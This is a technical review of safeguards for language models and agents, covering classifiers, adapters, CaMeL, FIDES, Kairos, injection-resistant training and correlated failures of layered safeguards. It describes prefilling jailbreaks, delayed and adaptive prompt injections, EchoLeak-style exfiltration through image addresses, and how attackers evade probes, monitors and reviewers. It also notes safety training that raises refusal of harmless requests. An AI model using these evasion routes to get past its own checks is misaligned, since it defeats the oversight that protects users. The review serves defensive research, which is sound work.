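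The drafting and checking made the retrained Qwen model take a third longer on a set of mathematics problems. A variant that skips the check for ordinary questions removed most of the delay.

Unlike a blocking filter, a trained model can also reply supportively when someone asks about self-harm, which is usually better than refusing. Cao and colleagues included a few hundred examples of such replies in the training data. On 153 disguised requests about self-harm, two other language models rated the retrained models' replies better than those of the original models with Llama Guard in 70% to 83% of cases.

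### A verdict before the first word

Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, describe a method called CASA, which makes the model classify a request before it replies. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images and sound. At the first step, the software allows only two tokens, one meaning "safe" and the other "unsafe". The rest of the reply depends on that verdict c as well as on the request x:

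P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x, c, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Training teaches the model to refuse after "unsafe" and to answer normally after "safe".

A small added attention module helps the model judge whether a request is safe. It compares the model's internal state for the request with a stored representation of a sentence warning that a query is malicious, and produces a value v. During training, v moved towards 1 for harmful requests and towards 0 for harmless ones. The software multiplies the model's score for "unsafe" by v and its score for "safe" by 1 − v.

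The table gives attack success rates for the 3-billion-parameter model, without any extra safety instructions in its prompt.

| Version | Images (JailbreakV-28k) | Images (MM-SafetyBench) | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 36.8% | 37.7% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.9% | 14.9% | 71.0% |
| Verdict without the added module | 13.2% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Verdict with the added module (CASA) | 4.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

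The verdict alone was less effective than ordinary safety training against the image attacks and only slightly more effective against the audio attacks. Most of CASA's advantage therefore came from the added module, which has its own weights.

CASA also blocked every attack in which the researchers supplied the first words of the reply. After ordinary safety training, these attacks succeeded on 16% to 67% of harmful questions, depending on the number of words supplied. With CASA, the model must give its verdict before it continues the supplied text. The protection therefore depends on the provider's software always running that step first, which is a small-scale version of complete mediation.

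Kumar and colleagues tested fixed attacks and acknowledged that more sophisticated ones could be harder to stop. To check that the modified model was still useful, they gave it 100 ordinary questions and a benchmark of questions about images. It did as well as the original model or better. Neither test shows whether it more often refused harmless requests that look alarming.

### Small parts that read a frozen model

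In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) left the main model, Qwen2.5 7B, unchanged and trained small add-on parts, called adapters, to run beside it. The most complex type of adapter is a shrunken copy of the main model, with 25 million parameters compared with the main model's 7 billion. It also takes the main model's internal state at every layer as input.

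An adapter can work as a classifier. The researchers compared adapters with two separate guard models, one of the same small size and one as large as the main model. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random unsafe example a higher score than a random safe one. For hate speech, the best adapter scored 0.98, the small guard 0.92 and the large guard 0.97. The gap between the adapter and the small guard was widest for detecting false statements in summaries, where the adapter scored 0.88, the small guard 0.61 and the large guard 0.89. The adapter added less than 1% to the computation needed to run the main model, while the large guard doubled it.

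The simplest adapter was a linear probe, similar to the one in Anthropic's production system. It nearly matched the best adapter on hate speech but scored only 0.83 on false statements. These figures measure accuracy on existing datasets, not resistance to an attacker.

An adapter can also change what the model writes. At each step, the main model produces a list of scores z_model for the possible next tokens, and the adapter produces its own list z_adapter. The system combines them:

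next-token probabilities = softmax(λ·z_model + (1 − λ)·z_adapter)

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. When λ is 1, the main model writes as usual, and lower values of λ give the adapter more influence. An operator can change λ without retraining anything, or use a second adapter to detect unsafe requests and lower λ only for those. Krishna and colleagues report that using the two adapters together improved safety on StrongREJECT by 93% and kept 98% of the main model's performance on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

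### What each design keeps separate

| Design | Own weights or code | Own view | Own authority to block | Own way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and check | No | Partly: the model rereads its own draft | No: the model has to act on its own verdict | No |
| CASA | Partly: a small added module | No: the model's internal state for the request | Partly: software forces a verdict, but the model writes the refusal | Partly: the module adjusts the model's verdict |
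| Adapter as classifier | Yes, but small | The model's internal state | Yes, if the surrounding software acts on the verdict | Partly: it depends on the model's own processing |
| Adapter that changes the reply | Yes, but small | The model's internal state | Partly: it changes the reply and does not block it | Partly, for the same reason |

Kumar and colleagues plotted Qwen2.5-Omni's internal states and found that harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups, even though many jailbreaks worked on the model. A model can therefore represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests and still give a harmful answer, which is why even a small component can gain a lot by reading the model's internal state.

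The drawback is that if an attack leads the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, a component that relies on that representation will probably make the same mistake. Text can alter these representations, as it altered Coalson and Hong's refusal direction. A separate classifier forms its own representation of the text, although similar training can lead it to the same error. The results for CASA and the adapters do not show how much this matters, because neither design was tested with attacks or datasets adapted to it.

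Later changes to the model are another risk. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1. The score for refusing harmful requests fell from 96.6 to 73.4, and the jailbreak score fell from 55.4 to 43.9. The two versions' internal states for the same text also differed greatly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An adapter trained on the old version would probably misread the new one, so developers would have to retrain it. A separate classifier that reads only text would work as before.

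Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away, and can just as easily run it without an external module.

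## Tests of agents whose instructions and data are kept apart

The classifiers and training methods above govern what a model writes. An agent also acts, by sending messages, changing files or making payments. The main threat to it is prompt injection, in which the user is honest but an attacker has put instructions in something the agent reads. Several research groups have built agents in which a separate program controls the actions, and many of these groups have tested theirs on the AgentDojo benchmark.

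AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, count 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases. In each injection case, the agent encounters an attacker's instruction while working on a user's task. Testers report the share of cases in which the attack achieves its goal and the share of user tasks the agent completes. When Hempel and colleagues tested an undefended agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 47.0% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 82.7% of the tasks when there was no attack.

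### One model that acts and one that reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, made of ordinary software, passes messages between them.

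Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2. A hidden instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can send or delete anything. The quarantined model may answer the privileged model directly only when the controller can check the answer, such as a choice from a few fixed categories.

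Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

A Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), pointed out another gap in the pattern that he had missed. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to look up the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

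### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
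2. An interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address counts as untrusted too.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, which allows sending only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

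An attacker who wrote the email can change the address in the third step but cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The changed address still has to pass the policy. Rewording the injection therefore helps the attacker much less than it would against a classifier or a trained refusal. Dongol's theorems also cover CaMeL, because it fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted.

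Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo. Two other groups have since rerun CaMeL while testing their own defences. Hempel and colleagues used three models, and *AgentSys* (2026) used a small OpenAI model.

| Rerun | Model | Attacks that succeed: undefended | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack: undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
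| Hempel and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 30.0% |

The security results agree closely. With GPT-4.1, about one of 629 attacks succeeded (0.2%). CaMeL also completed about as many tasks under attack (40.7%) as without one, so the injections had little effect on its work.

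With CaMeL, three of the four models completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without it, though Llama completed few to begin with. These reruns may make CaMeL look worse than it would be in careful use, because both groups were promoting a competing defence, and Hempel and colleagues ran every defence with no user present to approve blocked actions. CaMeL's planner also has to write code that handles a tool's result before the tool has run, so it must know the result's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports that AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave out the format and that CaMeL completed a reasonable number of tasks only after the researchers added it. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

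Planning in advance suits some tasks better than others. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for AgentDojo average only 4.9 tool calls, and the planner can usually list the possible cases beforehand. When the same researchers applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, early errors tended to carry through the rest of the plan. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, because an agent there has to work out what to do as it goes along. CaMeL's developers also report that it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

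### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after the last one. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the stricter label wins. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result:

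{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. It may send information only to people listed as readers on that information's label.

In an ordinary agent, these rules block a lot of useful work, because a single untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted values behind variable names, as in Willison's pattern, and shows the model everything else. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, a quarantined model can supply it in a restricted form. For example, it can answer yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?", and an attacker can hardly fit a command into that one bit. A policy can accept the attacker's small influence over such an answer while still rejecting free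 text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They did not include the restricted answers, which few tasks required. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the two rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
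| FIDES with the two rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same rules. But an agent without rules completed about 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 50% for FIDES. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 better understood how to work with hidden variables.

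Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without rules and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, so hiding the text prevented most of them. With the rules on, Costa and colleagues counted no successes, although AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three. They inspected such cases in all their tests and discounted those in which the rules had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text. They also labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company that installs FIDES has no such list and has to work out where an attacker could write.

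Many of the lost tasks were ones that the rules are supposed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. To the agent, this looks the same as an injection, since outside text determines what happens to the money. The user has authorized the agent to follow the document, but the labels cannot represent that.

### Holding an action until its consequences show

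Kairos, built by Hempel and colleagues, tries to recover the lost tasks by postponing the decision. It runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and places a monitor at the machine's only exits. The monitor receives the same file changes and network requests whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it wrote. This addresses the gap that Li and colleagues found in coding agents, where one tool blocked an action that another carried out.

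For each action with an effect outside the machine, the policy has three possible results:

- Refuse, if a rule forbids the action.
- Release, if the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or an address, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
- Hold, in every other case.

The agent keeps working while an action is on hold. Its file changes go into a copy that only it can use, and its outgoing requests are held while it receives a placeholder reply. A reviewer, either a person or a language model, later releases or discards the held actions. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the reviewer has to decide before the agent can continue.

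Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that follows a web guide with instructions to install a small script, which will run whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Legitimate guides include such scripts too, so a monitor that had to decide at once would either break normal work or let in an attack. Kairos holds the change instead. When the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, the policy blocks it, and the reviewer uses this evidence to discard the script. A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce strictly more policies than Schneider's monitors, which could only stop a program and had to decide at each step from the record so far.

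The next table compares defences that Hempel and colleagues ran on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Progent has a language model write rules for each task, and ordinary code then applies them to the agent's tool calls.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
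| Classifier that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The content classifier let through more attacks than CaMeL, and the agent completed hardly any more of its ordinary tasks. Kairos let through slightly more attacks than CaMeL, but the agent completed more than twice as many tasks. When Hempel and colleagues removed the reviewer and refused every action held for review, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. So the fixed rules provided the security, and the reviewer, which was GPT-4.1 in these tests, allowed the agent to complete more tasks. When there was no attack, the rules alone allowed 83% of the agent's actions.

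The reviewer is a weak point because it has to read untrusted text to judge held actions. Kairos limits the damage by letting the reviewer release only held actions, never overturn a refusal, and by treating a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal. Hempel and colleagues also ran *AutoDojo* (2026), a version of the benchmark in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% with no defence and 7.7% against Progent. In the attacks that succeeded against Kairos, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer took this as permission for whatever the document said. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, and one who knew the reviewer's instructions could probably do better.

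Kairos used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent on ordinary tasks and 33.6% more under attack. The monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. The drawback was larger on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where Kairos completed 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% with no defence, because later steps often depended on an action that was still on hold.

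These are the developers' own results, from a single run of each configuration. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that reported each tool call to the monitor. The benchmark therefore tested how well Kairos judges actions, not whether an action could bypass the monitor. Kairos also cannot follow data through the model. It compares the text of each outgoing action with what the agent has read, which relies on the agent not disguising the data. If an attacker got the agent to encode a secret first, the action would still go through the monitor, but the monitor might not detect the secret.

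### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to treat outside text as data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes several such methods. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give the developer's instructions priority over text from users. StruQ marks commands and data with reserved symbols and trains the model to follow only the commands (*LocalAlign*, 2026). SecAlign uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that obeys the injection. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, applies this to larger models that anyone can download, so outsiders have tested it repeatedly.

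The model does well against fixed attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on 2,002 pairs of AgentDojo episodes. Training reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of delayed injections, which tell the model to wait for a later message from the user, succeeded. The model's training had covered only single turns, and by the time a delayed instruction took effect, it was part of the conversation's history and the newest message came from the user.

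*Heads of Security* (2026), the newest test, used 100 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent. Basic injections succeeded 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 16% against the model without that training. In a different prompt layout, the latter model's rate fell from 46% to 10% when the user's task was repeated after the data, although a more forceful injection still succeeded 59% of the time. Success rates depend heavily on how testers arrange the text, so a rate measured in one layout is a poor guide to the rate in another.

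Attacks succeed much more often when they adapt to the defence. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attacked the model in the same setting with an automated search and reached 96%. *PISmith* (2026) trained a language model by trial and error to write injections. Averaged over many benchmarks, its single attempts succeeded 87% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while fixed attacks rarely worked. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured a smaller gap across several defences on one small model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

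These attackers were probably stronger than the one that faced Kairos, so the difference between 96% and 8.8% doesn't measure the benefit of a separate monitor. The comparison with CaMeL is more reliable. A trained model has to read an injection in order to ignore it, but CaMeL's planner never receives the attacker's text, so a better-worded injection can't change the plan.

Training also has side effects. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* links it to models relying on superficial features of the text and refusing harmless requests more often. A trained model is still more flexible than CaMeL, and a company can use one inside any of the designs above.

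### Why a rule in the prompt is not a monitor

Many agents have neither a monitor of this kind nor special training, and rely partly on written instructions such as "stay in this folder". Li and colleagues examined this when they compared coding agents with operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs, from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in today's agents. They found that 11 work essentially as they do in an operating system and 65 have no equivalent. Another 26 exist in a weaker form that depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that does not cover every route. The remaining 14 behave so differently that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies.

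Most of these verdicts are based on documents and argument, but Li and colleagues tested 25 of them by experiment on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three products ran in isolated containers with the same OpenAI model. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of the model's output. In others, the model issued the calls itself. The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, made 7 more precise and changed 2 from "missing" to "weaker". The researchers chose these mechanisms because the documents were unclear about them, so they are not a random sample of the 116.

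In runs with a real model, good behaviour sometimes made up for missing protection. Most of the tools had no check against overwriting a change that someone else had just made to a file, but the model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file. The model also behaved differently in different products. In one test, the agent contacted an internal computer in all five runs with Codex CLI, one of five with Gemini CLI, and none with Claude Code. The model was the same in each, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each product gives it. Five runs are too few to show that a model will always behave well.

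Li and colleagues then judged common defences by Anderson's three requirements. A rule in the prompt fails all of them. It does not always take effect, because the model may ignore it. Attackers can tamper with it, because their text enters the same input and can override it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network that people cannot fully inspect. Instruction-hierarchy training and SecAlign partly meet the requirement that the check always runs, and fail the other two. In designs such as CaMeL, which keep the decision outside the model, the check always runs and resists tampering, but people can only partly verify it. A sandbox around the whole agent meets all three, though it cannot distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one that uses the same permissions.

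Li and colleagues conclude from this that a prompt rule cannot serve as a reference monitor, however well the rule is worded or the model is trained. The conclusion follows from Anderson's definition, but a developer cannot learn from it how often such a rule will fail. Li and colleagues also warn that moving the check outside is not enough if the check misses some routes or is itself a model that reads the agent's text. Two of the products use a model as their permission monitor, and both blocked the action in every test where the monitor's reply did not arrive or made no sense.

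### Policies, approvals and harmful text

Each of these designs needs someone to decide what to trust. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to write and update security policies. This worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still struggles with the permission systems that cloud services use. FIDES needs labels as well as rules, and the labels can be wrong. Costa and colleagues labelled each email as readable by its sender and recipients, although someone may since have forwarded it. In Progent, a language model can write the rules, which saves work but again relies on a learned judgement that can be wrong.

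When a policy does not settle a case, the system can ask the user, but as with the email assistant, people may stop reading what they approve. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as they could. If a person had replaced Kairos's reviewer on AgentDojo, they would have had to decide on about one in six ordinary actions, though Kairos groups some of these together. At that rate, a short task would need few decisions, but an agent that works all day would need many.

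A monitor that checks actions cannot stop harm that requires no forbidden action. An attacker can write an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and both CaMeL and FIDES will display that summary. Dongol's agent that pays the wrong payee is a similar case, because the false detail is part of a payment the user wanted. An answer can also leak data by itself. In the EchoLeak attack, which Dongol describes, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the web address of an image in its reply, and the user's program sent the data out when it loaded the image. Willison had warned about such images two years earlier and advised designers to restrict the addresses an assistant may display. A strict policy can treat displaying an image as an action, but it cannot do this for a persuasive lie or a reply that persuades the user to copy private data onto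 a website.

Jailbreaks fall outside these designs altogether. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and CaMeL builds its whole plan from them.

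## Whether the layers fail together

An action monitor cannot stop a jailbreak, so developers defend against jailbreaks mainly by combining text-based safeguards, such as trained refusal and a content classifier. A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses, however well it performs alone.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose a model's trained refusal misses 5% of attacks and a separate module also misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that examine the same input:

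P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is 0.3, the joint miss rate is

0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate for independent misses. The table gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the model's misses that the module stops | Chance of at least one success in 100 separate attempts |
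|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 99% |

Real attackers learn from each refusal instead of choosing attempts at random, and they look for requests that both safeguards miss, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

A module is still worth having when the correlation is 0.3, because it stops two thirds of the attacks that get past the model. But a developer who assumed independence would expect it to stop 95%. The formula doesn't apply to a module that rewrites the prompt, such as SmoothLLM.

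### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

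Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

Similar teaching does not explain this, because the shared faults Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

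The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

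AI safeguards may fail together for the same reason, since some harmful requests are hard for any judge to recognise. Attackers also search for shared failures, whereas Knight and Leveson used random test cases.

### Jailbreaks that carry over between models

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another. To find out when this happens, Angell, Brinkmann and He ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They also compared how the models represent text by finding, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly. Two models count as similar if these sets of 100 mostly overlap.

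In every pair of highly similar models, the prompts that worked best on one also tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs shared jailbreaks too, so similarity is not the only cause.

The researchers then made three pairs of models more alike by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer than the comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

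Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text and that strengthening trained-in safeguards cannot fix it. They therefore recommend external safeguards such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but they did not test any. Many content classifiers are fine-tuned language models. If similar representations allow a jailbreak to work on two chatbots, a classifier built from the same model as the chatbot it guards might have the same flaw.

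There is reason to expect a chatbot and a classifier to share fewer weaknesses than two chatbots do. A jailbreak has to make the chatbot answer and also make the classifier rate the text as harmless, and developers train the two systems separately for these different tasks. An output classifier also reads the reply, where harmful content may be obvious even if the request was disguised.

Anthropic built its prototype classifiers from the same model they guarded. The classifiers still blocked most of the attacks that had got past the model's safety training, though they also refused many harmless requests. An external safeguard can therefore be useful even when it is built from the model it protects. The test does not show whether classifiers built from an unrelated model would have done better.

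### Overlap between two kinds of classifier

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two jailbreak detectors on 5,924 prompts, just over half of them malicious. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here relied mainly on how often words or word fragments appear. The other, Mamba-130M, is a small neural network that processes text in order. Each misjudged about 4% of the prompts, and only 23% of the errors overlapped. Majhi and colleagues conclude that the two detectors fail on separate inputs.

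Yet 23% is much more overlap than we would expect if the detectors' errors were independent. With error rates of about 4%, the expected overlap would be 2% to 4%, depending on how it is counted. The reported overlap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, close to the 0.3 in the worked example. The 23% also includes harmless prompts that both detectors blocked, so it does not measure only missed attacks.

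The differences were larger on less familiar prompts. When Majhi and colleagues tested the detectors on attacks from sources they had left out of the training data, the SVMs caught at most 27% and Mamba 97.5%. But Mamba's reported precision implies it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. On prompts with disguised spelling, the SVMs caught over 90%, while a larger neural classifier based on Google's Gemma caught only 56%.

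Majhi and colleagues also combined Mamba with a word-frequency classifier, which checked every prompt first and passed only low-confidence cases to Mamba. The word-frequency classifier rated 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless with high confidence, so Mamba never checked them. Two detectors with different weaknesses therefore help only if both check the attack. Anthropic's production system also works in stages, so an attack that its probe rates as harmless does not reach the larger classifier.

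### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap among safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text and four language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

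| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and one judge are worth about 2. All six possible pairs of judges shared significantly more misses than chance would produce, including the pairs from different companies. Buying a second judge from another supplier therefore doesn't ensure independence.

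A safeguard's accuracy alone was also a poor guide to how much it added. Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and added either the fourth judge or the rules. Across the four sets, the fourth judge caught a total of 22 dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, and the rules caught 86. These totals count actions referred to a human as missed. When referrals counted as catches, the totals were much closer, at 21 and 31.

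Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed.

The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to these safeguards. The rules list forbidden patterns, so someone who knew them could write a dangerous action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection from areas they did not target. On that collection, the failures of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

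### When the attacker adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned open model, then used automated attacks that adapted to the safeguards to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests. The safeguards included a guard classifier, two probes on the model's activations, a filter for improbable text and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

An adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard, so a harmful request can get past two safeguards in separate tests even if no single prompt would get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured separately which requests succeeded against each safeguard, whether the same prompt got past several, and how well attacks worked on the whole system.

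Even on the unguarded model, success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had correlations slightly above 0.62, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. This resembles Knight and Leveson's explanation for shared programming faults. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that similarities in their design were the reason.

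Estimates based on testing each safeguard alone made the whole system look better than it was. They understated attack success in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, and they put the refusal rate for harmless test requests at 60%, when the system refused 83%.

The guard classifier provided most of the protection, reducing the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, with a thirtieth of the search effort. A safeguard's test results therefore depend partly on which attack the testers choose.

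One of the probes distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the search had found wordings that it scored as harmless. This attacker could check each candidate prompt against the probe, which a customer of a commercial chatbot usually cannot do. Still, the result is reason for caution about the gain Anthropic found from combining a probe with a classifier, since Anthropic measured it on a fixed set of attacks.

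### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Developers can also combine several alignment methods within one model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection this adds depends heavily on whether the methods fail together. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

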